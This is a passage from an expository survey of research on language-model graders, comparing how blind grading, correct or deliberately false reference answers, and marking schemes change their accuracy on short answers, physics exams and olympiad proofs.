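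Models that grade with the reference answer still make errors, mainly where an answer can take many forms. GPT-4o scored 96.8 percent on multiple choice, but 90.2 on expressions and 90.8 on short texts. Math-verify, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, scored 83.6 percent on numbers and 8.6 percent on texts.

Yan and colleagues also made a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong graders had split three to two. GPT-4o had the best score, 72.6 percent, but 709 of the responses are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9 percent. Scores are low partly because of how the set was selected. At least two of the five graders misjudged each response, so those five could not have averaged more than 60 percent in the selection round. The results show that having the correct answer doesn't settle every case, but they can't be used to estimate how often matching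 goes wrong on ordinary responses.

In both sets, the grader decides whether a response agrees with the reference answer. Scout's 16 points measure how much worse it graded because it lacked that answer or didn't use it. They don't measure how well it detects faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

### Results from 2026

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on calculations about perovskite solar cells. It compared their verdicts with a computed ground truth, which avoids the problem of human markers using the same reference answer as the grader.

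| Grader | Correct answer in the prompt | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Answers called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.98 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 0.67 | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 0.09 | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.62 | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.11 | 58.0% | 62.1% |

When given the correct answer, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the ground truth on 99.4 percent of responses. About a fifth of the responses were right, but without the correct answer, Qwen3-14B marked nearly half of all responses right and Qwen3-8B marked more than three fifths right.

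The figures also allow an estimate of how often the blind graders accepted right answers. If a fifth of the responses are right and Qwen3-14B accepts 45.7 percent of the wrong ones, it must accept roughly 59 percent of the right ones to reach 48.4 percent overall. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, those two rates give an AUC of about 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The same estimate for Qwen3-8B is about 0.6.

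These graders accepted about half of the wrong answers, whereas a grader that silently solved each question but knew few of the answers would have rejected nearly everything. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports similar leniency in experiments covering three languages, which is consistent with the wrongful acceptances that Chandak and colleagues counted. The gain doesn't show whether the grader had tried to solve the question and failed, or had not seriously tried.

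The size of these gains will soon be out of date. Both Qwen3 models are small, and a grader that can already answer more of the questions gains less from being given the answers. *LiveBench* (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo, when grading without the correct answers, had error rates far above a reasonable level on competition mathematics and logic puzzles. A 2026 model can solve many such problems, and should grade them better for that reason alone.

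### Why benchmarks grade against a key

Benchmark builders mostly want to measure how good the candidates are, so they are right to give the grader the correct answer. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions in many languages, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its grader. The grader is prompted to check whether the response contains the same factual answer as the key, without penalizing extra detail.

A program could compare the answers with less compute, but it first has to find the answer in the response. If it uses fixed text patterns to do this, the score partly measures how neatly a model formats its answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports how often such patterns fail. On a set of school science questions, they failed on 97.6 percent of responses from EuroLLM 1.7B and on none from the 9B version. On the graduate-level GPQA, they failed on 21.2 percent of responses from Apertus 70B.

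A stronger argument against blind grading is that it can hide differences between models. Suppose that one model answers 20 percent of the solar-cell questions correctly and another 80 percent, and that Qwen3-14B grades both with the acceptance rates estimated above. Graded blind, the two models would score about 48 and 56 percent, a difference of 8 points instead of 60. Graded with the key, they would score about 25 and 69 percent, which is still inaccurate but leaves a clear difference between them.

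Clearer rules could often prevent the mistakes that graders make when they have the answer key. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) describes a manual check of mathematics grading on 100 items. Gemma 2 27B accepted 15 percent of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o rejected 10 percent of the right ones. All these errors concerned units. The two graders seem to have applied different levels of strictness, which the prompt could have specified. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives its human markers rules of this sort. If the reference says "December 20", then "December" is incorrect, but "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the addition isn't false.

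Those rules also define a correct answer as one that means the same as a reference answer. Checks on benchmark graders commonly work this way. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two people labeled each of 300 responses with the reference answer in view, and the grader's verdicts matched theirs 92.67 percent of the time. This is the right check for a grader that will always have the reference answer. But the people and the model only had to compare each response with that answer, so their agreement could have been just as high even if none of them could have answered any of the questions.

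*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately when given the reference answer. Such models can therefore be useful as inexpensive graders when a reference is available. But because a model can grade well with the reference even if it knows nothing about the subject, its score with the reference can't be used to predict how well it will grade without one.

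The single-response results of Krumdick and colleagues show how badly such a prediction can go:

| Grader | κ with no reference | κ with the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o has the highest agreement without the reference answer and the third highest with it, while Phi 4 ranks fourth without it and second with it. The margins of error are about 0.05 either way, so the order of models with close scores means little, but the difference between GPT-4o and Phi 4 without the reference answer is 0.20. An evaluator who chose between the two by their scores with the reference answer would pick Phi 4, which is the worse grader without it.

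## Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one

A false reference answer, unlike a correct one, can distinguish a grader that compares answers from one that works out the problem itself. Suppose the prompt for the bookstore question gives the correct answer as $295, when it is actually $280. A grader that only compares answers will reject $280 and accept $295. A grader that relies on its own arithmetic will do the opposite. Both will reject $115, so that answer can't be used to tell them apart.

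Two rates therefore describe how a grader handles false references:

- *d* is the share of right candidates that it rejects.
- *m* is the share of candidates matching the false reference that it accepts.

A grader that perfectly matches candidates against the reference scores 1 on both measures, while one that knows every answer and ignores the reference scores 0. A weak grader rejects some correct candidates whatever the prompt contains, so *d* means little until we compare it with the same grader's rate in the blind condition.

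False references also occur by accident, like the ones Krumdick and colleagues found in MT-Bench. A grader can produce one itself. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had graders answer each question before grading it, and when they answered wrongly, they marked down correct candidates for disagreeing. Two studies from 2026 inserted false references on purpose, with seemingly contradictory results. One found that graders defer to a false reference, and the other found that they override it.

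### Physics answers and false solutions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers that GPT-3.5 had written for an earlier study. The answers were to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most worth one or two marks. Three human markers graded each answer, and their majority vote set the standard. The markers gave full marks to 652 answers (56.6 percent).

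The models marked every answer blind, then with the correct solution, then with a false one. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to make each false solution by changing the correct solution in one of five ways: shift it by a factor of ten, flip a sign, replace a zero with another number, switch the multiple-choice option or double the main figure. The table gives the fractional error, which is the average distance between the model's mark and the human mark, divided by the marks available. The committee's mark is the mean of the five models' marks.

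| Grader | Blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

The correct solution lowered the committee's error by 0.044, and the false one raised it by 0.189. The two changes aren't directly comparable, because a correct solution could lower the error by at most 0.127, while a false one could raise it by much more.

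The damage is clearest on the 652 answers with full marks, where any error is a mark wrongly withheld. The models withheld roughly 4 to 12 percent of the marks when they graded blind or with the correct solution, and 29 to 60 percent with the false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. Even with the false solution, though, every model still credited many right answers that contradicted it. A grader that only matched answers to the solution would have withheld nearly all the marks, at least on the one-mark questions.

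Yeadon and colleagues also measured whether the models ranked the answers by quality in the same order as the human markers, using a rank correlation (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). The committee's correlation was 0.849 blind, 0.885 with the correct solution and 0.772 with the false one. They conclude that false solutions leave the ranking intact, but this is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it seems. GPT-3.5 never saw the false solutions, so there was no particular reason for its wrong answers to match them. A false solution could therefore lower the marks of right answers but seldom cause a wrong answer to be ranked above them.

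A grader can often defer to a false solution and still have a rank correlation well above zero. As a simplified case, suppose 56.6 percent of the answers deserve full marks and the rest deserve none. A grader that fails half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones still has a rank correlation of 0.55. With the false solutions, the individual models had correlations between 0.59 and 0.74. Averaging their marks can raise the committee's correlation further, because a right answer that one model fails may still get marks from another.

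Giving the models the correct solutions reduced one kind of mistake but not another. Without the solutions, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these put the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool at 4,198,320 newtons instead of 2.8 × 10⁷, because it left out the pressure of the air above the water. With the solutions, the number of such cases fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. A grader can use a solution of 9.4 yards to spot a wildly wrong figure, but not to decide whether to accept 9.361.

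Other parts of the study had no false-solution condition. The models marked 771 university exam questions only blind, and the committee's error was 0.216 and its rank correlation 0.696. Three models graded 1,400 scientific plots without a model answer and reached rank correlations above 0.83.

On 55 sets of short physics essays, adding guidance and marked examples to the prompt cut the committee's error from 13.4 to 3.2 marks out of 100. The rank correlation between the committee's marks and the human markers' was near zero before and after. The examples seem to have taught the models what marks people usually give, without helping them tell a better essay from a worse one. The human markers hardly agreed on how to rank the essays either, so there was little consistent ranking for the models to reproduce.

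Three features of the design limit what the false-solution result can show. The answers came from an old language model and may contain different mistakes from a student's. The graders returned a mark without writing out any reasoning. Their instructions also changed between conditions. They had to assess scientific correctness when blind, but when given a solution they had to mark the answer against it and "be strict about what earns credit", although they could credit an alternative method that was clearly correct. A model that failed a right answer for contradicting the false solution was therefore partly following its instructions.

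### Factual questions with swapped references

*Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen graders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four sets of short factual questions. NQ-Open comes from search queries, PopQA covers people and things of varying fame, SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. Each question had a true reference and a false one, and GPT-4o wrote a candidate answer to match each. The graders judged all four combinations of reference and candidate.

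The researchers made the false references in two main ways. A *random swap* uses the answer to another question in the same set, provided it is the same type of answer. One such swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon, the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup, with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A *plausible swap* uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

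A verdict counted as correct if it agreed with the reference in the prompt, whether or not the reference was true. If the reference was Joyce John II, the grader had to accept that name and reject Buffon. By this measure, random swaps on SciQ cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, but GPT-5's only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. The last two columns of the table give *d* and *m* for these swaps.

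| Grader | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Right answers rejected (*d*) | Matching answers accepted (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
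| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o's 49.8 percent came from a consistent pattern rather than random guessing. When the reference was false, the right answer contradicted the reference and the matching answer contradicted the model's own knowledge, and GPT-4o rejected nearly all of both. In effect, a candidate had to agree with both the reference and the model's knowledge. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B usually accepted a candidate that agreed with either one. GPT-5 judged candidates almost entirely by whether they matched the reference. Qwen2.5-72B relied most on its own knowledge, accepting 77 percent of the right answers and fewer than half of the matching ones.

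To test whether the graders' own beliefs caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers found questions where a grader's answer differed from the true reference and used the grader's answer as the false reference. The gap in accuracy between true and false references then almost disappeared. The graders could evidently follow an altered reference, as long as it didn't contradict their own answers.

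This comparison has two weaknesses. Because of how the questions were selected, the grader knew less about them and had less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Some of the answers treated as wrong may also be acceptable. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as a word meaning the separation of church and state, where the reference had "separationism".

### How far the two studies disagree

Part of the contradiction comes from the scoring. Yeadon and colleagues compare each mark with the human mark, so a grader that follows a false solution makes an error. *Judging Against the Reference* counts the same behavior as correct. When each question has one right candidate and one that matches the false reference,

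accuracy against the reference = (*d* + *m*)/2

accuracy against the truth = 1 − (*d* + *m*)/2

GPT-5's 95.3 percent on SciQ would therefore be 4.7 percent if the score were based on the correct answers. GPT-4o gets about 50 percent either way. A developer would prefer GPT-5 for applying an answer key, but not for catching mistakes in the key.

Another difference is that the physics study measured only the effect on *d*, because nobody wrote candidates to match its false solutions. If *Judging Against the Reference* had also used only right candidates, it would have found that GPT-4o rejected 85.5 percent of them when the reference was false, and would probably have called this deference. Nearly all of GPT-4o's overriding is in *m*, which the physics study could not measure. So for GPT-4o and several other graders, the two studies' results are compatible.

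A real difference between graders remains. In the table, *m* on SciQ ranges from 14 to 99 percent. Qwen2.5-72B resisted the false reference on both measures. Possible reasons for the difference include how absurd the false answer is, how well the grader has learned the true one, how the prompt presents the reference, and whether the grader reasons before deciding.

### What leads a grader to follow a false reference

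The absurdity of the swapped-in answer clearly affects GPT-4o. On SciQ, it accepted 14.0 percent of the matching answers after a random swap and 60.5 percent after a plausible one. On NQ-Open, its acceptance rate rose from 26.8 to 71.2 percent. The share of right answers it rejected changed much less, from 85.5 to 93.7 percent on SciQ. The false solutions in the physics study, with their doubled figures and misplaced decimal points, are closer to plausible swaps, so by this reasoning they should have been relatively easy to follow.

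The effect of an answer's absurdity is hard to separate from the effect of the grader's knowledge, however. When the researchers replaced people's names with famous ones, such as Elizabeth II, graders departed from the reference more than with obscure names. *Judging Against the Reference* attributes this to stronger knowledge about famous people. But a grader can see that Elizabeth II is an absurd answer to a question about goalkeepers because it knows who she was, while it may know nothing that rules out an obscure name.

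Facts that change quickly are better evidence for the role of knowledge. On FreshQA, swapped references caused less trouble for these facts than for facts that never change, and a model is likely to have firmer beliefs about facts that never change.

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested graders on values that a model is unlikely to know from training, because they depend on the conversation. An AI agent fills in the details of a software request, such as a rental car's ID number, and the grader judges each detail. The prompt included a note giving the expected value and its source. The researchers then replaced the value in the note with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two sets of tasks, four graders accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. With little knowledge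 of their own to use, the graders moved toward the reference on both *d* and *m*.

In a third set, fixed rules generated the wrong values, and the graders had accepted at most 11.4 percent of them before the change. The false notes raised acceptance on this set by no more than 20.2 points, which suggests that graders are less likely to accept an implausible value even when they can't recall the right one. The largest general-purpose model in these tests had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest graders.

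A grader that can identify the correct answer on its own can still repeat a wrong one it is given. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio models on speech recordings with wrong labels. Without a label, Gemini 3 Flash identified the speaker's emotion in 47 percent of clips and the language in all of them. It repeated a wrong emotion label in 58 to 85 percent of clips, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt, but never repeated a wrong language label. This is consistent with the idea that a grader follows labels it can't check. But Audio Flamingo 3 identified the language in 99 percent of clips without a label and still repeated a wrong language label in 89 percent when it appeared as a hint in the grading criteria. When the same label came before the question, the model repeated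 it in only 7 percent of clips.

The wording around a reference has a similar effect. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 48.7 points lower with randomly swapped references than with true ones. Telling it to judge only by the reference, and not to use outside knowledge, reduced the gap to 34.1 points. A different grading prompt from earlier research increased it to 74.3 points. Wording therefore accounts for much of the variation, but GPT-4o didn't reliably match answers to the reference even when explicitly told to.

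*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) varied how authoritative the false information seemed. The graders checked answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The prompt included the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. With only this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also included a line from an amendment record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, Gemini caught 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. These three models regained most of the lost catches, but also raised some false alarms, when the prompt presented the same line as an unverified note or warned that the record was incomplete. A smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, recovered few of its losses.

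The evidence on reasoning is mixed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step before marking physics answers, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. Some of this was better marking in general, since its error also fell from 0.185 to 0.108 when it marked blind and from 0.112 to 0.066 with correct solutions. Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4o more independent when the false reference was absurd, widening its accuracy gap for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. For plausible swaps, the gap narrowed from 22.0 to 17.8 points, so reasoning brought GPT-4o closer to the reference in that case.

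Results also differ for models trained to reason before they answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error of 0.391 when given false solutions, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 0.369. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B accepted over 90 percent of the SciQ answers that matched the wrong reference, while the ordinary versions accepted fewer than 20 percent. But the reasoning versions also accepted more correct answers that contradicted the reference, which is the opposite of deferring to it. For Qwen3-4B, that share rose from 9 to 76 percent. Reasoning seems to have made the two Qwen models more willing to accept an answer either because it matched the reference or because it was correct.

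### What a wrong reference can and can't reveal

Giving a model a wrong answer can reveal a dependence that comparing its performance with and without the correct answer misses. In the physics study, the false solution increased Grok 4.1's error by 0.272, more than for any other model, so Grok relied heavily on the solution in its prompt. The correct solution reduced its error by only 0.011 because Grok had already marked most of the answers well without it.

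A grader that follows a false reference may still be able to check answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognize nearly every outdated citation from the documents, but stopped doing so once a record contradicted them. The condition measures which source the grader follows when two conflict, and a single line of the prompt can change that.

Resistance to a false reference is just as easy to misread. In one test, the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was Bing Russell, an actor. GPT-4o rejected the answer "Bing Russell" and gave Shere Khan as the correct one. It compared the candidate with the answer it had already learned instead of the reference, as a silent solver does. Its resistance on such questions therefore gives no reason to expect that it could find a mistake in an answer to a question it can't solve.

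The audio models needed more than memory to resist wrong language labels, because they had to identify the language from the recording. But they were still answering the question again and comparing their answer with the label.

For a more informative test, the evaluator would first ask the grader each question and keep only those it repeatedly gets wrong. The evaluator would then pair a false reference with correct candidates and with candidates that match the reference, and report *d* and *m* separately. If the grader rejects a matching candidate on these questions, it can't be relying on knowledge of the correct answer. It might be comparing the candidate with its own wrong answer, so the evaluator would also need to see whether it accepts the correct candidates. If it does, and it can point to an error in the matching candidate, such as an impossible unit or a step that doesn't follow,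 it has probably checked the work.

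## Grading proofs with and without a worked solution

A grader that has the correct answer to a short question can often grade a response by comparing two numbers, but proofs are harder to compare. In Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to find all positive integers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* is the same for every sufficiently large *n*. The only solution, *a* = *b* = 1, is easy to guess. The hard part is proving that no other pair works, so a badly flawed proof can still end with the right answer. In other problems, the statement to be proved is given, so every candidate proof ends with the same line.

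A valid proof may also differ from the reference solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) in which the proof depends on the fact that a polynomial with two neighboring zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and all different. The reference solution proves this fact twice, using two different theorems. A candidate could still prove it in a third way, which the grader would have to judge without help from the reference solution.

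The marking scheme for this problem awards one point for reducing it to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. A proof with a flawed last step can earn at most 5 of the 7 points, and one that stops after the first of the three later steps can earn at most 3. The scheme adds little mathematics to the reference solution, but it specifies how many points unfinished work earns, which a grader can't derive from the problem, however good it is at mathematics.

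### Reference solutions and marking schemes tested separately

Ma and colleagues measured how much each kind of help contributes. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs of 145 problems from six competitions, with OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each writing one proof per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85 percent of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. The experts used the schemes to score the proofs from 0 to 7, but could also credit other valid approaches. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5 percent of the time.

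Six models graded the proofs under four conditions. The table gives the results for o3. The mean error is the average absolute difference between its score and the experts' score. Bias is the average signed difference, so a positive bias means the grader was too generous. Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) compares proofs of the same problem in pairs, and 1 again means the grader and the experts put them in the same order.

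| Materials given to o3 | Mean error | Within one point | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.680 | 49.5% | +0.924 | 0.435 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | 65.3% | +0.478 | 0.481 |
| Marking scheme | 1.069 | 72.8% | −0.381 | 0.477 |
| Both | 0.964 | 76.5% | −0.008 | 0.502 |

The marking scheme alone reduced o3's error by 0.61 points, and the reference solution alone reduced it by 0.35. The difference was much larger for DeepSeek-R1, whose error was 2.84 with neither, 2.74 with the solution and 1.30 with the scheme. Adding the solution to the scheme reduced the error further only for o3. It increased the error of the other five graders, slightly in some cases and clearly in others.

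### Learning the scale and finding errors

A grader can become more accurate because it finds a flaw it had missed, or because it learns how many points to deduct for a flaw it had already noticed. Suppose that three proofs deserve 0, 2 and 7 points, and a grader that sees only the proofs gives them 2, 4 and 7. Its mean error is 1.33 points. If it then reads the marking scheme and gives 0, 2 and 7, the error disappears, but it already had the proofs in the right order. If it had instead given the worst proof 7 points because it overlooked a false claim, the order would have been wrong too. Rank agreement with the correct scores therefore gives some indication of why the grader improved.

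| Grader | Mean error, blind → both materials | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 → 0.96 | +0.92 → −0.01 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 → 1.06 | +1.03 → +0.30 | 0.40 → 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 → 1.37 | +1.57 → +0.76 | 0.43 → 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 → 1.34 | +1.50 → +0.63 | 0.32 → 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 → 1.36 | +2.58 → +0.73 | 0.10 → 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 → 2.20 | +2.61 → +1.82 | 0.21 → 0.48 |

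When given both materials, o3 lost all of its bias, but its rank agreement rose by only 0.07. o4-mini showed a similar pattern. Much of the improvement in these two models seems to come from using the grading scale more accurately. The other graders, especially DeepSeek-R1, also became better at distinguishing stronger proofs from weaker ones.

Two further experiments support the idea that the scale matters. In the first, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a new marking scheme, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the same prompt as the original. The mean error was 1.330 with the solution alone, 1.156 with the new scheme added, and 0.964 with the scheme the experts had used. So about half of the original scheme's reduction in error depended on the experts having used that scheme. Rank agreement was no worse with the new scheme (0.515 against 0.502). In the second experiment,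 graders with both the solution and the scheme had to follow the scheme exactly and penalize any deviation. The harsher grading reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's error from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27, but both models ranked the proofs less well than before.

Rank agreement doesn't always reveal when a grader misses a flaw, though. If all three proofs of a problem deserve 0 and a blind grader gives each a 6, its bias is +6, but it hasn't ranked them wrongly because they are tied. This matters on ProofBench, where even the strongest models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30 percent of the problems. Some of the fall in bias could therefore come from graders finding errors that they missed when grading blind.

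In one case, the blind o3 called a proof of a Putnam competition problem "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With both materials, it pointed out that an inequality in the proof fails for some values, and gave it 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's two scores differed most, by at least 4 points each. In 80 percent of them, a polished presentation hid a fundamental logical error. The materials evidently helped o3 detect such errors, but they also gave it a correct argument to compare with the faulty one.

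### Weak proofs and unsolved problems

When grading blind, o3 overscored the weakest proofs the most, giving those that the experts scored from 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than it did with the materials. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that a blind grader can't tell how far a proof has progressed toward a solution. Random grading mistakes would also produce some of this pattern, because no proof can be scored below 0 or above 7.

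The researchers also divided the problems by how well o3's own proof had scored. On problems where it had earned 2 points or fewer, o3 over-scored proofs by 1.4 points when grading blind. This resembles Krumdick and colleagues' finding that graders do badly on questions they can't answer, but it isn't clear that failing to solve a problem made o3 any more generous. One of the three proofs for each problem was o3's own, so the problems it failed also tended to have weak proofs, and its over-scoring on these problems was no worse than on weak proofs in general.

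A smaller test, using proofs that two weaker models wrote for 36 problems, shows most clearly how much generous grading can affect the results. The experts gave about 70 percent of these proofs a score of 0. The mean error of o3 was 1.76 blind and 0.49 with both materials, while GPT-4o's was 3.93 and 2.46. A grader that gave every proof 0 without reading it would have had a mean error of 0.85, the proofs' average score. That is well below o3's blind error, and below GPT-4o's error even with both materials.

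Choosing the best of several proofs of one problem is a fairer test of whether a grader can tell good proofs from bad, because a grader that adds a point to every score still ranks the same proof highest. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five runs of o3 with a worked solution and a marking scheme. The proofs it chose had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for choosing the best proof every time. When o3 scored proofs from 0 to 7 without either, it chose significantly worse proofs than the graders that had a marking scheme.

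*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) repeated this test with two other graders and got a different result. With 32 judgments averaged per proof, GPT-OSS-120B chose no better when the prompt included a correct proof or marking scheme, and Qwen3-235B chose worse. The test is too small to settle the question, because only 14 of the 29 problems had any correct proof to choose and a single problem changes the accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

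Even ProofGrader's scores were off by more than a point for 23 percent of the ProofBench proofs, and they were too high about as often as too low. It gave high scores to some proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. It also gave almost no points to some correct proofs because the writer had first tried an approach that failed, whereas the experts had graded only the final argument.

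### What a "rubric" contained

Mahdavi and colleagues also compared how a reference affects the grading of proofs and of problems with a final answer. A simple classifier can do well on a collection of graded proofs by picking up on their style, and final answers offer a check that is less open to this problem. The researchers chose 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. The main grader was Qwen3-30B, and its verdict was the majority result of five runs. They measured *precision*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

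Giving the grader a rubric increased precision from 60.4 to 92.3 percent on the final-answer problems, but only from 22.9 to 24.5 percent on proofs from 2025 competitions. These results don't establish that rubrics help with calculations and not with proofs, because the researchers used the word "rubric" for two different things. For a final-answer problem, the rubric was just the reference answer, so the large gain came from matching answers. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task simpler, since the grader only had to compare two answers. For a proof, the rubric was a real marking scheme, and grading required more than matching.

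Their appendix includes results for a third set of candidates, the ProofBench proofs, and for a stronger grader.

| Candidates | Content of the rubric | Precision, Qwen3-30B | Precision, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer solutions | Reference answer | 60.4% → 92.3% | 86.2% → 99.6% |
| Proofs from 2025 competitions | Marking scheme | 22.9% → 24.5% | 46.3% → 44.3% |
| ProofBench proofs | Marking scheme | 39.2% → 60.8% | 73.6% → 80.0% |

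A marking scheme did help Qwen3-30B on ProofBench. Precision is low wherever correct proofs are rare, but we can allow for this by measuring how much the scheme reduced the number of flawed proofs accepted. It reduced that number by about 8 percent for the 2025 competitions and about 61 percent for ProofBench. One likely reason for the difference is that ProofBench's experts scored the proofs with those same schemes. The 2025 set is also harder, and stronger models wrote its correct proofs.

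Part of the disagreement on ProofBench may again come from the scale. The prompt told the grader to accept any proof worth at least 5 of 7 points, but Mahdavi and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it earned at least 6.

Changing the prompt had a far greater effect on the 2025 proofs than adding a marking scheme did. With a stricter prompt and no reference of any kind, Qwen3-30B's precision rose from 22.9 to 57.6 percent, and it still accepted 87 percent of the correct proofs. The final-answer problems give a less flattering picture of the same prompt. There the grader accepted only 16 percent of the solutions with right answers and, by calculation from its precision, about 8 percent of those with wrong ones. With the ordinary prompt it had accepted 67 and 44 percent. The strict prompt made it reject far more of everything, without making it better at separating right answers from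 wrong. (Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and the strict prompt says to reject those.)

Training had a similar effect. After reinforcement learning on proofs with human verdicts, the grader's precision on the 2025 proofs was 54.0 percent without a marking scheme. Its precision on final answers rose only from 60.4 to 62.6 percent, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the grader mostly learned to notice missing justifications and to apply the right standard, and did not get better at following the mathematics. If so, a grader can learn how strict to be without seeing a reference.

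A correct solution doesn't always help a strong grader find errors either. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs for problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USAMO, both of them hard. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, for an accuracy of 85 percent. Neither giving it a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

### Proofs with planted errors

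Models wrote the proofs discussed so far without help. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, instead took the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors in them, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems. They chose each error to lose a certain number of points under the marking scheme. The resulting benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 candidate proofs. Each follows the reference solution's approach, so the grader rarely meets an unfamiliar argument. But much of each candidate also agrees with the reference, including parts that depend on a planted error.

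The measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Like the κ used for short answers, it corrects for chance, but it also takes account of how far apart two scores are:

QWK = 1 − (Σ *wO*)/(Σ *wE*), with *w* = (*i* − *j*)²/49

The sums run over all pairs of scores *i* and *j* from 0 to 7. *O* is how often the grader gave one score and the expert gave the other, and *E* is how often this would happen by chance. A disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one point.

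Two experts independently scored the candidates, and their scores agreed with a QWK of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues use 0.70 as the minimum for acceptable grading, a threshold from automated scoring in education, and no model reached it. The table shows some of the models' results, each based on the average of 16 scores per candidate.

| Grader | QWK, blind | QWK, both materials | Bias, blind | Bias, both materials |
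|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning version | 0.42 | 0.69 | −1.46 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.68 | −0.25 | +0.44 |
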